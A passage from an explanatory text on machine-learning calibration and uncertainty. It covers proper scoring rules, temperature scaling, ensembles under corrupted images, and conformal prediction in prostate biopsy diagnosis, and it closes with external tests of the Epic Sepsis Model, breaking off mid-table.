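Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have a disease. A model that gives every patient a 10% probability of disease is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the patients with that score have it. A second model gives 82% to a tenth of the patients and 2% to the rest, and these match the actual rates of disease in the two groups. Both models have an ECE of zero, but only the second is useful for telling which patients are more likely to have the disease.

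Proper scoring rules can separate them. A scoring rule gives each prediction a penalty, and it is proper if a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting the true probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability p and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

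The last term is zero only when p = q, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating. The term q(1 − q) is small when the model sorts patients into groups where nearly everyone has the disease or nearly no one does. The useless model's average Brier score is 0.090 and the second model's is 0.032. With many classes, the Brier score sums the squared differences over all of them.

Log loss is also a proper scoring rule. Its penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the correct class. The useless model averages 0.325 and the second model averages 0.135. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. The penalty is 4.6 when the correct class is given a probability of 1% and 6.9 when it is given 0.1%. It has no upper limit, so a few such mistakes can dominate the average.

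Both rules mix calibration with the ability to tell cases apart, so neither replaces the ECE. A classifier's Brier score may improve because its answers are more accurate, even if its confidence scores are still as poorly calibrated. It therefore makes sense to report accuracy, a proper scoring rule and a calibration measure together.

### Temperature scaling

A classifier's last step turns one raw number per class, called a logit, into scores that sum to 1. The usual formula is the softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature:

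score of class k = e^(z_k / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

Take an image with logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "fox" and 1 for "dog":

| | Cat | Fox | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Score at T = 1 (unchanged) | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| Logit divided by 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score at T = 2 | 63% | 23% | 14% |

"Cat" keeps the highest score because dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the logits, and a larger logit always gets a larger score. The error rate therefore stays the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proved that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property.

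The developer chooses T by minimising the log loss on the calibration set. Suppose that set has five images that all have the logits above: three cats, a fox and a dog. At T = 1 the average log loss is 1.17, mainly because the fox and the dog had low scores. At T = 2 it is 0.96. It is lowest near T = 2.4, where the score for "cat" is 58%, close to the 60% of images that were cats. A real calibration set contains thousands of different sets of logits, and the developer chooses a single T for all of them.

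Having only one parameter helps when labelled data is scarce. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which fits a separate weight for every pair of classes. On CIFAR-100 they had to fit 10,100 parameters on only 5,000 images, and ResNet-110's calibration error rose from 16.5% to 25.5%. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the frequency observed in its bin, reduced the calibration error to 2.7%. However, it also changed some top answers, which raised the share of wrong answers from 27.8% to 34.8%.

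But a single parameter can only lower all the scores or raise them all. In the table of 400 images, a temperature above 1 would bring the three highest scores closer to the actual accuracy, but it would also lower the 0.65 scores, which were already too low.

The method can also fail on a small calibration set. If the network classifies every image in the set correctly, the log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes every score towards 100%. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at 1 or above. This prevents the failure, but the method can then no longer correct a network whose scores are too low.

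### Methods that act during training

Temperature scaling works on a finished network. Other methods change how developers train the network, or how many networks they train.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of one fixed value for each. The developer starts with a prior distribution, and the training data D turn it into a posterior distribution, which gives more weight to parameter values w that fit the data. The prediction averages over all of them:

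p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually a separate bell curve for each parameter, which doubles the number of values to learn. Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a long random walk through the possible parameter values and visits the better-fitting ones more often. It approximates the posterior more closely but is much slower. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, comparisons with very long Markov chain Monte Carlo runs show that the faster approximations often differ substantially from the posterior.

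Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each training step, and developers originally used it to stop networks from memorising their training data. Dropout sampling continues to switch off random units after training. The developer runs the same image through the network many times, with different units off each time, and averages the scores.

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting values. If three of five networks give "cat" 95% and the other two give it 5%, the average is 59%, even though each network is confident. Averaging helps only where the networks make different mistakes.

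Modified loss functions discourage high scores during training. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compares the three most common. Label smoothing changes the training target. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.05, the target is 95.5% for the correct class instead of 100%, and 0.5% for each other class. Entropy regularisation lowers the loss when the network spreads its scores over the classes. Focal loss multiplies the log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the correct class's score, so that images the network already classifies correctly with high confidence count for little. At γ = 3, an image whose correct class scores 0.9 has a thousandth of its usual weight.

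| Method | Training | Network runs per answer | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One network, then a fit that takes about a second | 1 | 1 network |
| Variational inference | One network with twice the parameters | One per sample | 2 networks |
| Dropout sampling | One network | One per sample | 1 network |
| Deep ensemble | Several networks | One per network | All of the networks |
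| Changed loss | One network | 1 | 1 network |

The number of runs matters much more for a camera that has to process 30 images a second than for a clinic that screens a few dozen patients a day.

### Increasingly corrupted images

Guo and colleagues drew their calibration and test images from the same source. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when the images change after calibration. They applied 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each, and measured the ECE of several methods on all 80 versions of the test images. Their ensembles had ten networks, and their dropout sampling used 128 runs per image.

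| Method | CIFAR-10, median ECE | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median ECE | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout sampling | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling cut the median calibration error across corruptions by more than half, but the error was still above 18% for the worst quarter of corruptions. The method sets the temperature using clean images and does not adjust it when image quality drops.

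Ensembles did best under strong corruption. The team tested whether this was because ten networks have more parameters than one, but single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated. Five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. Variational inference did well on small images but was hard to get working on ImageNet.

Temperature scaling can also make calibration worse. In a test on online advertising data, with some inputs scrambled to simulate change, it raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%.

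### Newer networks

Guo and colleagues tested convolutional networks, which use small filters to scan an image for local patterns. By 2021 the best image classifiers had different designs. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models from 16 families and found that some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated. These included the Vision Transformer, which divides an image into patches and compares every patch with every other. The newer models' calibration also deteriorated more slowly as images became more corrupted.

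This contradicted the idea that more accurate networks are necessarily more overconfident. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated on strongly corrupted ones. The amount of training data made little difference. For one network, the ECE after temperature scaling stayed at about 1.8% when the initial training set was increased from 1.3 million to 300 million images. Minderer and colleagues suspected that the network's design mattered most.

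In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 9.4%, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6%.

On corrupted images, the uncorrected models' calibration improved. Corruption usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, so confidence scores that start out too low move closer to the actual accuracy. Temperature scaling removes that initial underconfidence. At the two highest intensities of corruption, it left EVA's ECE 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points higher than with no correction. A developer who tested only on clean images would have missed this, because temperature scaling improved calibration there.

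Hekler and colleagues then retrained some of the networks on four kinds of medical images, including skin photographs and chest X-rays. On these images, the convolutional networks, including ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than the transformers. When the researchers corrupted the skin images, calibration error rose along with the error rate for every design. They concluded that the newer models' robustness on ImageNet came from training on huge numbers of similar photographs. This conclusion does not fit easily with Minderer's result on the amount of training data, and neither study isolated the cause. A network's calibration on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence about its calibration on medical scans.

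Roschewitz and colleagues tested changes closer to those a hospital might see, such as new scanners and different patients. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms and retinal photographs. Models that started from a foundation model, a network already trained on a very large general dataset, were better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Averaging three models improved calibration further. Changing the loss function improved the raw scores, but gave no consistent benefit when developers also corrected the scores after training.

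For single models, the team's most effective correction was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration set, at about a tenth of its size. This improved calibration on changed data but often worsened it on familiar data, probably because the textures push the temperature up, which lowers the model's confidence on all images. Adding textures did not help ensembles, for which ordinary temperature scaling of each model before averaging worked better.

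Recent results on satellite images confirm that correcting a model's confidence on clean data has limits. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), one model had an ECE of 0.400 on images with heavy simulated cloud. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images left that error almost unchanged, at 0.403. The method still works well when it is fitted on labelled images from the conditions in which the model will operate.

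### Can noise and lack of knowledge be separated?

Ensembles and dropout sampling produce several predictions for each image, so developers can apply the entropy calculation described earlier. The average entropy of the predictions estimates noise, and the disagreement between them estimates lack of knowledge. If the split works, disagreement should be high on unfamiliar images, and the noise estimate should be high on images that people find ambiguous.

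In practice the two estimates are often correlated. *Position* (2025), a paper about language-model agents, cites an ImageNet ensemble in which the correlation was almost perfect. The noise estimate and the ensemble's disagreement were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar images, and also at predicting where human labellers differed. When the correlation is that strong, the second estimate adds almost no information. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) points out that some correlation is natural, because noisy cases also tend to be rare in the training data.

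One response is to estimate the two quantities by separate methods. In *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025), which tracks objects in video, the resulting estimates had a correlation of only 0.048. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) also used separate methods, but its Bayesian network's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.91. A low correlation doesn't show that the estimates measure the right things, since two meaningless numbers could also be uncorrelated. The tracking study's better evidence is that its estimate of lack of knowledge fell from 0.57 to 0.24 as the models got larger, while its noise estimate depended mostly on the dataset.

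Extra labels offer a more direct check. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) trained part of a text classifier on how much human labellers disagreed. The correlation between the resulting noise estimate and human disagreement was 0.785, but fell to 0.356 without that part. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) explains why ordinary data may not be enough for models that predict a number. If each input is measured only once, a large error could come from noise or from a gap in what the model has learned. Two independent measurements of the same input have different noise but share the model's mistake, so errors that move together indicate such a gap.

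Most image collections have only one label per image. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) show in *Position* that bias in the models makes the estimate of noise too high and the estimate of ignorance too low. A developer relying on these estimates could decide against collecting more data where it would help.

An imperfect split can still be useful when the two estimates are combined, because the combination only needs to predict errors well, which can be tested on held-out data. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) estimates both kinds of uncertainty for models that predict numbers and uses held-out data to weight them. Across 17 datasets, its ranges were on average 28.3% and 17.5% narrower than those from two methods that each estimate only one kind, at the same intended coverage.

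### What a calibrated score means for the next image

A calibrated score applies to the next image only if that image comes from the same source as the test images. Like overall sensitivity, it can also hide a group on which the classifier is less accurate. For example, 100 images might score 0.9, 50 from each of two cameras, with the classifier getting 48 right from one camera and 42 from the other. The scores are calibrated overall, since 90 of the 100 images are classified correctly, but the classifier is right on only 84% of those from the second camera.

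As in the screening studies, calibration depends on who decides the correct label. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes that the standard correction methods assume one correct label per image. If three doctors grade each scan and the majority decides, a calibrated confidence of 0.9 is the probability of matching the majority, and scans where one doctor disagreed are treated the same as unanimous ones.

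Calibration also does not limit the number of mistakes. A classifier that is right 60% of the time can be perfectly calibrated, and temperature scaling does not change its error rate. For a clinic that refers low-scoring cases to a doctor, accuracy may matter more. Minderer and colleagues compared a more accurate model with a better-calibrated one for this kind of referral, and the more accurate model performed better overall unless the system abstained on more than about 70% of images.

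The most serious risk is an input of a kind that was absent from the training data. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then added sequences from 60 other classes to the test data. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with confidence of 0.9 or higher were correct. The classifiers had no output for "none of these", and no correction based on the ten training classes could have shown how often an input would belong to none of them. Conformal prediction can turn such scores into prediction sets with a stated coverage even when the scores are poorly calibrated, but it also requires new inputs to resemble the data used for calibration.

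## Conformal prediction in the diagnosis of prostate cancer

A prostate biopsy is a thin core of tissue that a pathologist examines under a microscope to check for cancer and judge how aggressive any cancer looks. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, added conformal prediction to an AI system that does both from scanned slides. The slides came from a Stockholm screening trial of men aged 50 to 69. The team trained the system on 6,951 biopsies from 1,069 men, set aside 837 from 123 men for calibration, and tested it on 794 from another 123 men.

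On its own, the system misclassified 14 of the 794 test biopsies (1.8%), missing ten cancers and raising four false alarms. With conformal prediction, it gave each biopsy a prediction set containing "benign", "cancer" or both, with a target coverage of 99.9%. A set with both labels is inconclusive, so a pathologist has to make the diagnosis. This happened for 175 biopsies (22%). Of the other 619, the system classified 618 correctly and missed one cancer.

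Part of this improvement comes from sending the difficult cases to a pathologist. Sending the 22% of biopsies with the lowest confidence scores would also have removed many errors. Conformal prediction adds a rule for choosing the threshold, with a guarantee about how often the resulting prediction sets will be wrong. The final error rate also depends on how accurately the pathologist diagnoses the 175 flagged biopsies, which the study did not test.

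### The algorithm

Olsson and colleagues used split conformal prediction, the most common version. It works with any model that gives a confidence score to each possible label:

1. Train the model on one part of the labelled data and then leave it unchanged.
2. For each of the n cases in the calibration set, compute a nonconformity score, which is high when the correct label fits the model's output badly. The usual choice is 1 minus the confidence score of the correct label.
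3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here 1 − α is the target coverage and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, compute the nonconformity score of every possible label. The prediction set contains each label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If k is larger than n, there is no k-th score, and the set has to contain every label.

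With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.72. The prediction set then contains every label with a confidence score of at least 28%. Here is what happens to three made-up biopsies when the system grades cancers from 1 (least aggressive) to 5:

| Biopsy | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Prediction set |
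|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% | {1} |
| B | 3% | 55% | 32% | 7% | 3% | {2, 3} |
| C | 25% | 24% | 20% | 16% | 15% | empty |

No grade reaches 28% for biopsy C, so its set is empty. An empty set never contains the correct label, but it is easy to notice, so the biopsy can be passed to a pathologist.

### Why the coverage holds

The new case's correct label is not yet known, but it has a score, which together with the 99 calibration scores makes 100. If the cases are exchangeable, so are these scores, and the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (assuming no ties). The prediction set contains the correct label exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. This means that its rank among the 100 is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100.

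The same argument works for any n and any target:

Pr(correct label is in the set) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Rounding up can raise the coverage above the target, but by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise it further. The "+ 1" accounts for the new case. With 100 calibration cases, for example, using the 90th smallest score would give coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, so the algorithm uses the 91st.

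The proof does not require the model to be accurate or well calibrated, so a poor model also reaches the target coverage, but with larger prediction sets. But the calibration cases must not be used for training, because a network usually gives higher confidence scores to the correct labels of cases it was trained on, which would make the threshold too strict for new cases.

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s. Their original version, now called full conformal prediction, needs no data split. For each possible label, it adds the new case to the labelled data with that label, retrains the model and computes the scores of all n + 1 cases. The label stays in the set unless the new case's score is among the highest. When the label is correct, training has treated all n + 1 cases alike, so the argument about ranks still applies.

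Full conformal prediction uses every labelled case for both training and calibration, but with 1,000 classes it requires retraining the model 1,000 times for each image. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, made this practical in two ways. First, a faster conformal predictor removes implausible labels, using up 0.5 percentage points of the permitted error rate, and the full method tests only the rest. Second, they keep the network fixed and retrain only a simple classifier on top of it, using a formula that updates the classifier without starting again. On ImageNet this adds about 30 milliseconds per image, and coverage varied less than when the labelled cases were split between training and calibration.

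### Was 99.9% within reach?

Olsson and colleagues ran the algorithm separately for each class, which is called class-wise or Mondrian conformal prediction. They set the threshold for including "cancer" in a prediction set using only the cancers in the calibration set, and the threshold for "benign" using only the benign biopsies. The guarantee then holds within each class, so good results on benign tissue cannot make up for missed cancers.

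The drawback is that each class needs enough calibration cases of its own. For a target of 99.9%, k is larger than n whenever n is below 999. The calibration set had 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancers, so the algorithm as set out above would have put both labels in every prediction set and sent all 794 test biopsies to a pathologist.

The paper describes a slightly different rule, which keeps a label if more than 0.1% of the calibration cases in that class have a more extreme score. With so few cases, the rule drops a label only when its score is worse than every calibration score in its class. By the argument about ranks, this guarantees coverage of 471/472 (99.8%) for benign biopsies and 366/367 (99.7%) for cancers. This would allow an average of about two errors in the 794 test biopsies, and the team saw one. That is a good result, but it does not establish an error rate of 0.1%, because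 the exact binomial interval for 1 error in 794 goes up to 0.7%.

Even these figures assume that the biopsies are exchangeable, and the 837 in the calibration set came from only 123 men, about seven each. Like the repeat photographs in the eye-screening study, they probably contain less information than the same number of biopsies from different men would.

For grading, the team chose much lower targets. One was 67%, because a panel of specialists had earlier defined consensus as agreement by two thirds of its members. These are the results for the 354 test biopsies with cancer:

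| | Correct grade missed | Correct grade alone | Correct grade among several |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 117 (33%) | 237 (67%) | – |
| Prediction sets, 67% target | 108 (31%) | 174 (49%) | 72 (20%) |
| Prediction sets, 80% target | 69 (19%) | 132 (37%) | 153 (43%) |

The first column includes empty sets. Coverage was close to both targets, but at 80% the system gave a single correct grade for little more than a third of the cancers.

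That may fairly reflect how uncertain grading is. The team also ran the system on 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had each graded. The sets with a 67% target contained 65% of the specialists' individual votes, and those with an 80% target contained 83%. Prediction sets don't always match expert opinion this well. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the prediction sets from three conformal methods with labels from several experts per image. The sets reliably covered the true class, but often also included unlikely classes.

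### Slides from other laboratories

The coverage guarantee failed when test slides came from a different setting than the training slides. To isolate the effect of the scanner, Olsson and colleagues trained the system on images from one make of scanner and tested it on 449 slides scanned with another. The error rate exceeded the permitted rate at every target they tried. When training and test images came from the same scanner, the coverage held. The guarantee also failed on 330 slides from Karolinska University Hospital and 1,220 from Stavanger University Hospital, where both the laboratory and the scanner were different.

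The theory predicts this failure, because these slides are not exchangeable with the calibration set. The team suggests using the failure as a warning. They used a standard test for whether two samples have the same distribution to compare the system's predictions on new slides with those on the calibration set. They estimated that 49 slides were enough to detect the new scanner, 10 to detect the change at Karolinska and 12 at Stavanger. A hospital could run such a check before relying on the system. It would still have to recalibrate on its own slides or use one of the conformal methods for changing data covered in a later section.

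The team also collected 179 biopsies of rare tissue types, including harmless growths that look like cancer and cancers that look harmless. The system alone got 44 of them wrong (25%). With conformal prediction, it flagged 143 (80%), which is sensible because it had seen little or no such tissue in training. But it decided the other 36 without help and got 3 wrong, or one in twelve. Coverage was 98.3%, well short of 99.9%, and the system cleared none of the harmless growths.

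### The luck of the calibration set

The 90% in the worked example is an average, and the true coverage with one particular calibration set depends on where its 90th smallest score happens to fall. If the cases are independent, it is possible to work out how much this coverage varies. The true coverage is the share of all future cases whose score is no higher than the threshold. Replace each of the 99 calibration scores with the share of future cases that score lower. The result is 99 random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the 90th smallest of them. This quantity follows a known distribution, Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 101), or 3.0 percentage points. In general, the distribution is Beta(k, n + 1 − k). For a target of 90%, it gives:

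| Calibration cases | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 90% | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 35% | 20% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 43% | 11% |
| 99 | 90.0% | 3.0 points | 46% | 6% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 47% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | 48% | below 0.1% |

A larger calibration set doesn't make it less likely that coverage will fall below 90%. It makes the shortfall smaller.

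*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes the usual guarantee misleading in medicine. Coverage is guaranteed for calibration sets of any size only on average. Papers often present the guarantee as valid for any size. For example, the lung cancer study *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* describes a coverage guarantee that "holds at any sample size". When Kladny and colleagues tested a classifier for nine types of colon tissue, 19% of the calibration sets of ten images gave coverage below 85%, close to the 20% in the table.

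Their criticism of how people describe the guarantee is correct. They also argue that guarantees for a single calibration set become useful only when the set is very large, but whether this holds depends on the target. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, propose choosing a minimum coverage and a confidence level, then raising the threshold until the Beta distribution satisfies both. With 99 cases, using the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th gives at least 90% coverage for 97% of calibration sets. The 94th would fall just short of 95% confidence. Raising the threshold makes the prediction sets larger, because average coverage rises to 95%.

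The idea is not entirely new. Kladny and colleagues describe an equivalent guarantee that Vovk published in 2012, and the arithmetic is the same as for the exact binomial limits in the eye-screening trial. But the idea shows that 99 cases can support a useful statement about a single system.

Kladny and colleagues are right about targets like the one in the prostate study. A developer would need about 3,000 calibration cases in each class to be 95% confident that coverage is at least 99.9%, even with the highest calibration score as the threshold. By the rule of three, applied earlier to the eye-screening trial, 366 cancers can show only that the system misses at most about 0.8% of cancers. This bound is eight times the nominal error rate and assumes that the biopsies are independent.

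### Coverage for the individual patient

A patient would like to know the coverage for slides like their own. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 biopsies are routine and 100 show unusual tissue. If the prediction sets contain the correct label for 891 of the routine biopsies and 9 of the unusual ones, marginal coverage is 90%, but coverage is 99% for routine tissue and only 9% for unusual tissue.

This can happen when a model is confidently wrong about the hard cases. The size of a prediction set depends on the model's confidence scores, so a confident mistake produces a small set without the correct label, and the pathologist would get no warning on the cases where it mattered most.

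Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every slide unless its prediction sets are nearly useless. Biopsies almost identical to any given slide might be one in a million, so a calibration set of 99 would almost never include one. The calibration data would therefore look the same whether these rare biopsies were all benign or all cancerous, and the method would produce the same sets for them in both cases. To reach 90% coverage in both, it would have to include "benign" about 90% of the time and "cancer" about 90% of the time, so at least about 80% of these sets would contain both labels. The same reasoning applies to every other slide. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller et al., 2026) traces the formal result to Vovk (2012), Lei and Wasserman (2014), and Barber et al. (2021).

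Assuming that similar slides have similar chances of being cancerous would get around this, but the data cannot show that the assumption holds for every slide. A more modest solution is to guarantee coverage within groups chosen in advance. Class-wise calibration groups slides by their correct label. Group-wise calibration groups them by features known beforehand, such as the scanner or the patient's age, and computes a separate threshold for each group. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) cites a study of skin images in which group-wise calibration maintained coverage across demographic groups.

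Each group needs its own calibration cases, so the smallest groups have the least certain coverage. A hospital that divided 99 cases among ten groups would have about ten in each, as in the first row of the table above.

Braun and colleagues propose a way to look for groups that nobody has already identified. They train a second classifier to predict from a case's features whether its prediction set will contain the correct label. If coverage is 90% for everyone, no classifier can achieve a better expected Brier score than one that always predicts 90%. A classifier that does better on held-out cases is therefore evidence that some patients have higher coverage than others. In a simulated example, the method estimated that coverage differed from its target by an average of at least 7.6 percentage points. Finding no differences is weaker evidence that coverage is equal, because the second classifier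 may have missed them.

Researchers sometimes treat marginal coverage as if it applied to an individual patient. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point to medical papers that call the resulting uncertainty "personalized". *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) interprets a set containing diseases B and D as meaning that the patient has one of the two with 95% probability. A lung cancer paper, *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, writes the guarantee as a formula that holds for the given image. This is a mistake because the same method with 95% coverage can produce both an empty set, which cannot contain the correct label, and a set of all labels, which always contains it.

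### How people use prediction sets

In cancer detection, when a prediction set contains both labels, the pathologist learns only that the system could not rule out either one. Longer lists, such as possible grades or diagnoses, are meant to help a person choose. The main experiments tested this on members of the public instead of doctors.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with 450 people. The participants named objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, identified emotions in online comments, or classified names in sentences. Some had no help, some saw a model's top three answers, and some saw a conformal prediction set with about the same coverage as the top three. People with conformal sets were more accurate than those with three answers in all three tasks. In the emotion task, accuracy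 was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers. The conformal sets had no consistent effect on speed.

The conformal sets were shorter than the fixed lists, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels instead of three, and their length showed how uncertain the model was. The trial could not fully separate the effects of these two advantages. People gained most when the set had a single label. On objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people who saw its sets tended to do worse than people with no help.

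Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, got more mixed results from 600 people choosing among 1,000 labels. They compared conformal sets with the model's top answer and its top ten answers, both shown with confidence scores. Some of the images were heavily blurred or covered with artificial snow or frost:

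| Corrupted images | No help | Top answer | Top ten answers | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, sets of about 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, sets of about 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On easy images, participants did worse with the prediction sets than with the simpler displays. The sets helped most when the images were hard and the sets were short. When the sets grew to about 91 labels, participants did no better than without help. Even when the correct label was in the set, they often failed to pick it.

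One way to make people rely on the sets is to let them choose only from the labels in the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) tested this with 2,751 people, who gave 194,407 answers about photographs in 16 categories. Those who had to choose from the set did better than those who could also answer "Other" and pick a different label. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024), people with a free choice sometimes found the correct label when the set had missed it, but more often they gave a wrong answer when the set contained the correct one.

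This rule would be hard to justify in a hospital. A pathologist may know the patient's history or have test results that the model lacks, and a strict system would stop them from correcting a set they could see was wrong. It also matters whether a person improves on the model. In two of the three tasks in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, the model's top answer was right more often than the people who saw its sets were.

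Hullman and colleagues question whether a set is the best output to show a doctor. A set lists the possible diagnoses without showing which is most likely, so a doctor cannot weigh a small chance of melanoma against a large chance of psoriasis. Calibrated probabilities would allow that, but they are hard to obtain when there are many possible diagnoses. Sets suit decisions where the aim is to avoid the worst outcome. In interviews that Hullman and colleagues cite, clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous and to decide which patients should stay in hospital. Both uses depend on the set containing the dangerous condition whenever the patient has it, so they need high coverage for that condition in particular.

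## A sepsis alarm in new hospitals and guarantees under changed data

The prostate system, which lost its guarantee on slides from other laboratories, was a research project. The Epic Sepsis Model was already in use at hundreds of US hospitals when outside researchers found that it performed much worse than its developer had reported. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague.

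Epic Systems added the model to its medical-records software in 2018. The model recalculates each patient's risk score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has set.

### The 2021 test and Epic's reply

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published their test in June 2021. According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), it covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well the scores rank patients, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

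The model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Its scores were also poorly calibrated. Only 12% of alerts were right, so staff would have to check eight patients to find one case, as Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) quotes Epic's reply that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before launch. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed at least 67% of cases, and probably more. The threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

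Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. They made up 7% of the 2,552 cases, and the researchers cited the same percentage as evidence that the model added little. The model raised alerts in about 38 stays for every such patient.

### Why the figures differed

Researchers classify distribution shifts by what has changed. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the risk for a given input does not. Under label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but the mix of inputs among patients with a given outcome stays the same. Under concept shift, the risk for a given input changes.

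One difference between Epic's figures and Michigan's was the definition of sepsis. Epic counted stays that hospitals billed as sepsis, while the Michigan team used a definition closer to those of two federal health agencies. Changing the definition is a form of concept shift, because the same patient can count as a case in one test and not in the other. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes are imprecise.

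Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured this effect on a later version of the model. They tested the same scores for the same patients against three established definitions, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. They also cite an earlier study that used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83 for the original model, which is the top of Epic's range.

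The timing of the predictions probably mattered even more. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment when a clinician intervened. A later study of 77,000 Michigan patients, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024), tested how much the model relied on such information:

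| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All, at any point in the stay | 0.87 |
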